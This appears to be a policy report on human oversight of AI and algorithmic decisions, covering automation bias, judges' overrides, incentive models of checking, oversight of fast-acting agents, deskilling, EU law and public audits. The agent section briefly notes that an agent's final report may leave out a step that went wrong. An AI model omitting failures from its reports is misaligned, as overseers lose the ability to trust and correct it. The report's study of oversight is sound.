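Judges differ in how well they override an algorithm's score. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants accused of violence or with aggravating circumstances in their files, which the algorithm did not use. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this is a poor predictor of misconduct. A court that only counted overrides would not distinguish the two groups.

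Overrides can also be unfair. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. They found that judges departed from its advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences. If judges had always followed the tool, sentences would probably have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This is roughly the trade-off the legislature had wanted.

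Stevenson and Doleac also found that the tool's influence on judges shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see this as a reason to worry less about automation bias. The finding counts against the idea that people inevitably come to depend on whatever advice they get, but the scores are not very accurate. Across six pretrial tools, scores ranked a person who later reoffended or missed court above one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges may have learned that the scores added little to what they already knew, and they might respond differently to a tool that was nearly always right and gave good explanations.

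Some clinicians may be growing more reliant on AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single study, and it measured the clinicians' skill rather than whether they accepted wrong advice. But if the decline is real, these clinicians have more reason to follow the AI than before, and will find it harder to notice a tumour that the AI misses.

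## When human checking catches errors

Many organisations respond to AI errors by having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. This is a form of human oversight, which means that a person can check, change or stop an AI system's decisions. But people who see AI advice often accept wrong answers and reject right ones, so adding a person does not by itself improve decisions. Whether it helps depends on what that person knows, how much time they have, what they can do about a mistake, and whether they have an incentive to look for one.

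### What a checker needs

Suppose a caseworker must approve every refusal the AI recommends. To catch a wrong refusal, she needs the claimant's file as well as the recommendation, the competence to see that the two don't match, enough time to read them, and the authority to overrule the AI. If she has 40 seconds for each refusal, or if her manager complains about every override, she will sign nearly all of them. Her signature then shows an auditor who approved the refusal but does little to protect the claimant. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls this kind of oversight nominal, because the reviewer has a formal role but lacks the capacity or authority to contest the output.

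*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out more general conditions. An overseer needs causal power (an available action that would prevent the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and pick that action), self-control (the ability to pay attention and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Information and competence are part of epistemic access, and authority is a kind of causal power. Too little time can leave an overseer without the knowledge she needs, even when she has the file open.

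Some overseers only seem to have causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option". In the benefits office, overriding the AI would be a pseudo-option if every override went to a second officer who routinely restored the AI's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues' account implies that a caseworker in that position is not morally responsible for the wrong refusal, even though she signed it. Overseers seem to feel this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than people with a meaningful choice.

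In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. They distinguish three levels of success, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, for instance when the summarising tool can't read a scan. Error detection means spotting bad output that looks normal, which a caseworker who can manage a handover may still be unable to do. Synergy means correcting bad output and leaving good output unchanged, ideally so well that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

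Several people can also share oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. For example, a caseworker who finds a missing doctor's letter can correct one claim, while an analyst who sees that 30 of the last 40 missing letters were handwritten can have the scanner replaced.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how human checking could fail in a real benefits system. Caseworkers use a tool called Avola to help decide who is eligible, and its official description stresses that they have the final say. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, Avola receives out-of-date information about a citizen. Caseworkers think of it as software that simply applies the law, so they don't suspect a data error, and the citizen wrongly loses benefits. Even a caseworker who knew the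 law perfectly could miss the error, because Avola would have applied the law correctly to the outdated information.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

The best-known criticism of such safeguards comes from Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments treat human oversight as a reason to allow algorithms in high-stakes decisions.
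2. People can't reliably provide the protection that these policies expect of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe.
4. They also shift blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.
5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight, and make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it.

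To support the first premise, Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He looked for documents that discuss human involvement, so the sample can't show how common such policies are, but it shows that legislators and courts in many countries have relied on human involvement.

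Green argues that an agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving reviewers discretion to overrule the algorithm goes further, but people often use that discretion badly. Police in London, for example, thought that facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Policies that require meaningful human input usually expect the reviewer to understand the algorithm and weigh all the evidence. But explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and people give extra weight to the factors an algorithm emphasises.

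Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automation errors in several studies. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The judges in the previous section who outperformed a risk score are another exception.

Another reply is that some output is much easier to check than the predictions Green concentrates on. He argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. That is plausible when a judge assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge has no way to look up whether the defendant will. But a caseworker can find out whether a summary omits a doctor's letter by looking in the file. She may lack the time or motivation to look, but an office can do something about both.

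For the third premise, Green discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court warned about possible errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. A score could avoid this contradiction by tipping a close case without determining it, as a witness might, but judges' discretion would still offer little protection if they couldn't tell when the score was wrong. Green's examples don't show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't have promised human oversight.

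A clear example of the fourth premise comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but argues that the people who bought such a system and decided how to use it were more responsible.

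Green would still allow human checks, but he wants an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed checks work, and to wait for public approval before using the algorithm. *From human in the loop to institutional oversight* makes a similar case for courts. These reviews also depend on people, who may be busy or want the project to go ahead. But reviewers can ask for a test of how well caseworkers catch errors, which a caseworker with a single file can't provide.

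His argument is convincing against anyone who treats having a reviewer as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that checking fails everywhere. An office can test its own checks by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

### Why a sensible worker may not check

Suppose a company uses AI to enter invoices into its accounts. Each error costs €2,000. Checking an entry costs €20 in working time and catches 60% of errors. If 3% of entries are wrong, a check saves 0.03 × 0.6 × €2,000 = €36 on average, which is more than it costs. A worker who believes that only 1% are wrong expects a check to save €12 and skips it. The check pays for itself when the error rate is above about 1.7%.

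Correcting the worker's belief may not be enough. Suppose she knows that the error rate is 3%, but an error costs her only the equivalent of €500, in rework and an unpleasant meeting. The check then saves her €9 on average but takes €20 worth of effort, so she will reasonably skip it unless somebody makes her do it.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, develop this idea into a mathematical model. Unlike Qi and Wang's model, in which output falls because a worker overestimates the AI, theirs can produce bad results even when the worker judges the AI correctly. The worker chooses d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. If the worker finds an error, she redoes the task by hand. The chance of success is

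(1 − d)h + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)h

where h is the worker's success rate by hand, a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the share of AI errors that she detects. The three terms cover tasks done by hand, tasks the AI gets right, and AI errors that she finds and corrects. She weighs success against effort, and so does her employer, but the employer cares more about success and less about her effort.

The table uses the values from the paper's main illustration, where the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Doing the task by hand takes this worker effort valued at 2, of which the employer bears 30%.

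| What the worker does | Success rate | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Uses AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI and checks, as a good checker | 76% | 3.6 | 7.5 |

A good checker, who finds 42% of the AI's errors here, benefits both herself and her employer. But someone who finds errors very slowly gains too little from checking to do it. She will use the AI without checking because that suits her better than working by hand, but this leaves her employer worse off.

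Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice usually jumps from one of these options to another instead of shifting gradually, so a small improvement in the AI can make the results much worse. If the AI were right 55% of the time, the poor checker would work by hand and succeed 75% of the time, but once it is right 65% of the time, she hands over everything and her success rate falls to 65%. Getting slightly better at checking can also do harm. When a worker whose effort by hand is 1.25 becomes just good enough at checking to make the AI worth using, her success rate falls from 75% to 71%. Overestimating the AI makes such losses more common.

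In the model, employers can reduce these losses by rewarding workers for checking. This assumes they can observe how hard someone checks, which is difficult in practice. If the benefits office paid caseworkers for keeping files open, some would leave files open without checking them.

Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to records of a radiologist who read 38 X-ray cases with and without AI. The radiologist got every finding right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone did so in 36.8% of cases. According to the model, the radiologist caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The results are consistent with someone saving effort at the expense of accuracy, but they come from one person and few cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration rather than a test.

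### Explanations, evidence and stated confidence

If people miss errors because checking is too much work, putting the reasons for an answer next to it might help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 online participants, who each assessed eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong on half the claims.

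One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on which verdicts people used, although people rated them as helpful. They led people to read less of the evidence, which might be a sensible way to save time but would be a worry in an office that wants its staff to look at the file.

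Warren and colleagues found that 64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably makes people more likely to read it, though these participants also had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do. Everyone in the experiment could see evidence, so the results can't show how many errors it helped them catch. Participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Evidence can also mislead, as the dermatology physicians' experience with CORA suggests.

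Stated confidence did change behaviour. Participants used 63% of verdicts when the AI's certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was lower. But the researchers had chosen claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels, so following the more certain verdicts couldn't improve anyone's results. The experiment shows that people respond to a confidence figure even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Before displaying one, the benefits office should check in a local test that summaries marked 95% are complete about 95% of the time.

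Conformal prediction uses uncertainty in a more structured way. The AI produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people were more accurate on certain tasks when they had to choose from such a set. This method suits tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as diagnosing a rash, better than open-ended tasks, such as summarising a file.

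### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI could also withhold advice that is likely to be poor. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. In their experiment, 455 participants each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and pensions. They answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. For some participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two.

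| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice, perhaps because they had less advice to compare with their own views. Willingness fell slightly among the other participants, but this could be due to chance. The experts were the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, so they may not resemble financial advisers.

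All the advice in the experiment was good, and the AI abstained at random. The results therefore concern underreliance and can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. If an AI abstained on the cases it handles worst, its remaining advice would be better, and accepting more of it would make sense. But people might also assume that any advice it did give must be right.

### Deciding first, and learning from known errors

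Green thinks it is promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer. He cites two experiments in which people working with algorithms got better results this way. Deciding first ensures that people look at the case and gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's. But it takes nearly as long as working without AI, and people who answer first tend to reject too much good advice. It also doesn't help when the person and the AI make the same mistake. An office could reserve it for decisions where a wrong answer does serious harm, or send disagreements to a second person.

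General warnings seem to do little to prevent automation bias. According to research that Green cites, the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output, though training can reduce some aspects of it.

Training on a tool's known errors might work better, because it can show people where to look. The quiz teams in the previous section learned this way, but they received immediate feedback on many questions, which caseworkers rarely get. The benefits office could train caseworkers on the failures from its local test, then plant different failures to see whether the caseworkers catch more. Some of the planted failures should be of a kind the training didn't cover, since people who learn to look for missing doctor's letters may pay less attention to everything else.

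### Changing the work of checking

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

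A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. After two months, the researchers added features to the software, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors, and a way to message students. They also changed the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments.

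Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and all but one felt more competent at the task than before. But all but one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, and tutors were still unsure whether their comments mattered. The researchers conclude that redesigning the screen can't make up for a missing link between what overseers report and what happens to the system. They did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so the more enjoyable interface may not have helped them catch more.

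This suggests that the benefits office should tell caseworkers what happened to the errors they reported, and should make correcting a recommendation no harder than approving it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a busy caseworker a reason to let a doubtful recommendation pass.

### When the reviewer cannot judge the output

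An officer can check a number-plate reader by looking at the plate, but she has no such quick check when an AI system has read 3,000 pages of evidence and named the two most important witnesses. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that human review is often incoherent for tasks like the second. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, so a reviewer has to repeat the analysis to judge the result, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

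A caseworker who reads the whole file to verify a summary might as well have started with the file, but an office doesn't have to check every file equally. At the failure rates in the local test example (36% for files with handwritten letters and 1% for the others), the 100 handwritten files in a week's 1,000 contain 36 of the 45 bad summaries. By reading only those 100 files in full, caseworkers could catch up to 80% of the errors and still save time on the other 900. Random checks of 50 files would catch only about 2 of the 45, but the office also needs these checks to find out whether errors have shifted to other kinds of files.

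The office can also make summaries easier to check by having the tool link every statement to a page in the file. A caseworker can then verify a savings figure in a few seconds. Links don't help with omissions, but ordinary software could list every document in the file and mark the ones the summary doesn't mention.

When neither approach works, a reviewer's approval adds little. For example, a manager who can't judge an AI-written analysis of pension law needs a lawyer to review it or another source to compare it with.

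### Agents that act faster than people can approve

An AI agent may read messages, change records and send payments to finish one task. If it takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each one, an hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that approving every action of an agent on a long task is inherently impossible. When there are too many actions to review, people approve them without properly checking them.

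The book distinguishes three roles for a person. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and someone "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. The book recommends combining these roles according to the stakes. If only 6 of the agent's 600 actions are payments or other steps that are hard to undo, a person could spend a minute and a half checking each of those 6 and finish in 9 minutes.

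Staff watching the other 594 need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. If most alarms are false, staff will learn to ignore them. *Looks Fine to Me* found that the confidence of the people watching is a poor guide to whether they are catching the bad actions. Reviewers who look at the results afterwards need a record of what the agent did, because its final report may leave out a step that went wrong. Even with a good record, they may find harm to an individual too late to prevent it.

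Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The office could let an agent prepare payments but give it no access to the account that sends them, or cap the number of records it can change in an hour. A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time and stopping the agent prevents the harm, which it can't do once a payment has left the account.

### Losing the skill to check

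In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder, and operators can lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Organisations also tend to automate a task because machines do it better than people, and then ask the same people to monitor the machines. Green, who relies on her work, argues that training can't fully solve this problem.

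The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. People need practice to stay competent at oversight, but the AI now does the work they would have practised on. The benefits office might not notice the problem for years, because its experienced caseworkers learned by reading thousands of files. A new recruit who has only read summaries may not know what a suspicious file looks like.

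The best-known evidence on AI is the 2025 colonoscopy study that Bengio and colleagues cite. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so some of the fall may come from doctors paying less attention when working without AI. A hospital should take either explanation seriously, because its doctors will sometimes have to work without AI and must always be able to spot what it misses. The result covers only examinations done without AI, so it doesn't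 show that patients would be better off if doctors stopped using it.

An organisation can preserve skills by having staff do some cases without AI. If the benefits office withheld AI summaries on a random tenth of claims, a caseworker with 60 claims a day would decide 6 from the full file. Those claims could also serve as a control group and would show whether caseworkers' unaided accuracy is falling. It is unclear how much practice is enough, and the amount probably differs between reading a file and steering an endoscope.

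### What EU law requires

The European Union regulates human checking mainly through the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to both. The part on AI became Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation came into force three days later and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

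| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations promote knowledge of AI among their staff | Applies, in a weaker form since July |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Does not yet apply |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems assign suitable people to oversee them | Does not yet apply |
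| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Applies |

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to benefits, recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) states that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

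Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations must still promote adequate knowledge, but Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that they no longer have to ensure a specific level.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers must enable this awareness, and that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't reduce a caseworker's load from 60 claims to 30. Article 26 partly fills this gap. According to the summary in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, it requires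 the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, but the list omits time, which an office would have to treat as part of support.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, usually with a right to have a person intervene. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the amendments to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

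Under European guidance that Green cites, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture, so an office cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". A benefits office in the EU whose caseworkers approve AI refusals in 40 seconds, without opening the file, may therefore be breaking the law unless one of the exceptions covers it.

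## What audits and failures show about institutions

Few organisations publish how well they test their AI systems or how often their staff catch errors. Most of what outsiders know comes from public auditors, who can demand documents and question staff, and from inquiries and court cases after something has gone badly wrong. In 2026 auditors found that some public bodies could not list the AI systems they had, and that one had approved the systems it was buying despite seeing serious errors in them.

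### How Ontario scored AI note-taking systems

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes the medical notes. Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors that health-care providers can buy scribes from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals graded the notes that came back. All 20 approved systems made mistakes.

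| Error in the notes | Approved systems |
| --- | --- |
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented something, such as a blood test nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one recording | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 of 20 |

Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate, and these two may have been unusually hard. But 12 of the 20 systems named the wrong drug even in this short test, so the error is unlikely to be rare.

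Notes produced in real use could be worse than the test notes. Vendors ran the recordings through their systems on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited the results. Nobody watched, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best version.

The errors made little difference to which vendors won. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any one criterion, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still collected up to 407 points.

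The graders therefore knew about the errors, but a clinic choosing from the list might not, and could reasonably assume that an approved scribe writes accurate notes. OntarioMD, a doctors' support organisation, tells doctors to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had.

The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases. Supply Ontario disagreed, saying the existing weights were appropriate, but it accepted minimum scores and agreed to consider live demonstrations. The auditors warned that wrong notes could lead to harmful treatment, but they studied the purchase, not what happened to patients.

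The same audit found that a ministry had accepted weak evidence from a vendor. Ontario was preparing to verify people's identities online with facial recognition, and the vendor's own 2022 test report called its group of 214 people "too small". A later test of whether the system could detect spoofing included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either report. It has since told the auditors that it is introducing the system in phases, testing it with more diverse users and letting people verify their identity in person instead.

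The ministry also had little control over which AI tools its staff used. Microsoft's Copilot Chat was the only approved chatbot, but it accounted for 6% of use between April and August 2025, and other popular AI websites for 94%. Only 3% of staff had taken the government's AI course. The ministry says that it has since blocked high-risk sites and that about 23,000 people now use Copilot Chat each month.

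### Agencies that could not list their own AI

An organisation can't test a system it doesn't know it has. The US Small Business Administration told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had believed it had no AI to report for 2021 to 2023, but it was using a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer, according to GAO's May 2026 report, *AI in Small Business Contracting*.

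In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses but never published it, although it had said on its website that it would. Nobody could tell GAO why, because the staff responsible had left without documenting their decisions. The agency paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and published its first inventory in March 2026, with seven uses in early development. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to write procedures and assign responsibility for the inventory.

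The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had a poor inventory of its AI uses. GAO examined the June 2025 version, which listed 126 uses, and reported in March 2026 that 62 entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether the system was running.

Some systems were missing altogether. Criminal investigators had bought several AI tools for gathering online evidence and had not listed them. The IRS also paid a company, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, and the officials responsible told GAO that they hadn't known the company was using AI. At the time of GAO's review, the procurement office had not searched existing contracts for similar cases. A search for "AI" might miss them, because contracts often describe the result an agency wants rather than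 the technology.

Another consequence was duplicate work. Two IRS units had AI tools that analysed the same tax form for possible audits. Officials in one unit said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other tool sooner.

The agency was also losing the people who could have improved the list. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and the team overseeing AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The team then suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries. The IRS planned to use more AI but had not worked out which skills it needed. If staff cuts elsewhere lead the IRS to conduct fewer tax audits, it will also have fewer results with which to check and retrain the models that choose whom to audit.

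The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. It disagreed on one detail, whether an AI tool that several units use for different groups of taxpayers should have several entries. This matters for testing because a model that picks the right returns from large companies may do badly with the self-employed.

The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten agencies in New South Wales, Australia, that either used AI heavily or could gain most from it. All ten had a register of AI systems, but four listed only systems that had gone through the state's AI risk assessment, so their registers would miss any system that had skipped it. An earlier audit counted 357 AI tools across 21 of the state's 26 largest agencies, according to iTnews' *NSW auditor*.

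The Audit Office also checked 15 AI projects. Two had no risk assessment because they predated the assessment framework, and four had no cyber risk assessment. Only four of the ten agencies had considered how their IT procedures, including testing before and after launch, needed to change for AI. The state's Office of AI replied that a new policy, issued in July 2026, would improve some of these matters.

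An organisation can have a risk assessment on file that is incomplete. Cyber Daily reported that Revenue NSW, which collects fines and debts, wrote detailed risk assessments in 2023 and 2025, but auditors found that some lacked risk ratings and details of the safeguards.

Inventories are also a poor measure of how fast AI use is growing. Across 11 federal agencies, reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's July 2025 report on generative AI. Such increases may partly reflect late reporting. The IRS's list grew from 10 uses in 2022 to 126 in 2025, but the agency had started 43 uses before August 2022 that it did not list until 2023 or later.

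### What US federal rules require

A presidential order and an act of Congress require US agencies to keep AI inventories. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, also requires them to test some systems.

| Rule | Main requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) and Advancing American AI Act (2022) | Publish an inventory of AI uses every year |
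| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Test high-impact AI before use, assess and monitor its effects, train staff and provide human oversight |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Follow set practices when buying AI, including contract terms on testing |

According to GAO, inventories must include pilots and systems that an agency retired within the past year. Agencies may leave some uses, such as sensitive ones and certain research projects, out of the public version. The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory. The act's requirement runs through 2027, but OMB's guidance has no end date. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also tells agencies to report any waivers they have granted from the rules for high-impact AI.

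AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect, for instance on someone's rights or safety. A tool that recommends refusing benefit claims would probably qualify. A tool that only summarises claims can also be high-impact. If caseworkers decide from the summaries alone, the summaries are the principal basis for their decisions, whatever the official procedure is. An agency therefore can't classify a system correctly without knowing how its staff rely on it.

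Under OMB's memorandum M-25-21, agencies must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs poorly until they have fixed it. If they can't reduce the risks properly, they must stop using it for good. They had 365 days to document their compliance, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline. It lists the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs among those that had met the requirements. Some others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some agencies had reclassified systems so that the rules no longer applied. Reclassifying may have been right in some cases, but it is also the easiest way to comply, and an outsider can't tell whether it was justified without seeing how staff use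 the system.

### Testing what agencies buy

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 purchases by four US departments and agencies and drew on interviews with officials there and at the Commerce Department. Officials at all five had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at the federal standards institute said that no universal AI tests exist, because the systems vary so much.

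OMB's memorandum M-25-22 sensibly advises agencies that run their own evaluations to use data that the vendor can't see and that resemble the data the system will handle in use. But it only encourages agencies to test a product before they sign a contract, so some may still buy one before they know how well it works.

A contract can also make testing harder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help communities write disaster plans. The agency was short of time and used an existing contract that did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase.

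In another project, FEMA used AI to look for damaged buildings in aerial images. Officials found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but wrote none of this down, and FEMA renewed the contract for another year. Colleagues in another state could have used the system without learning of these weaknesses. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026.

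None of the four departments and agencies routinely recorded what it learned from buying AI, and all four agreed to start. Their comprehension gap had an unusual cause. A few officials held the correct belief, but it had not spread beyond them, and they might leave.

GAO did find better practice at Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in images. Maven gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases. Its early contracts had lacked clear performance requirements, and officials found that they could not hold vendors to account without them.

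### Averaged income in Australia and Michigan

Two of the best-known automation failures involved systems that followed fixed rules rather than AI that learns from data. They are still relevant here because officials acted on false beliefs about what the systems could establish.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The system divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to prove they owed nothing, often with payslips from years earlier.

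Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$500 when she earns nothing, but would be entitled to only A$50 if she earned A$1,000. The system would use her average income and calculate a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in total, although she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

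Ministers and senior officials believed, or said they believed, that the scheme would recover real overpayments, and the government expected it to save more than A$1 billion. But average income doesn't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Officials could have tested the method on 100 past claimants whose payslips they already had. The problem would have appeared immediately in the cases of people with irregular work, who are common among those claiming benefits for part of a year.

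In 2021 a Federal Court judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

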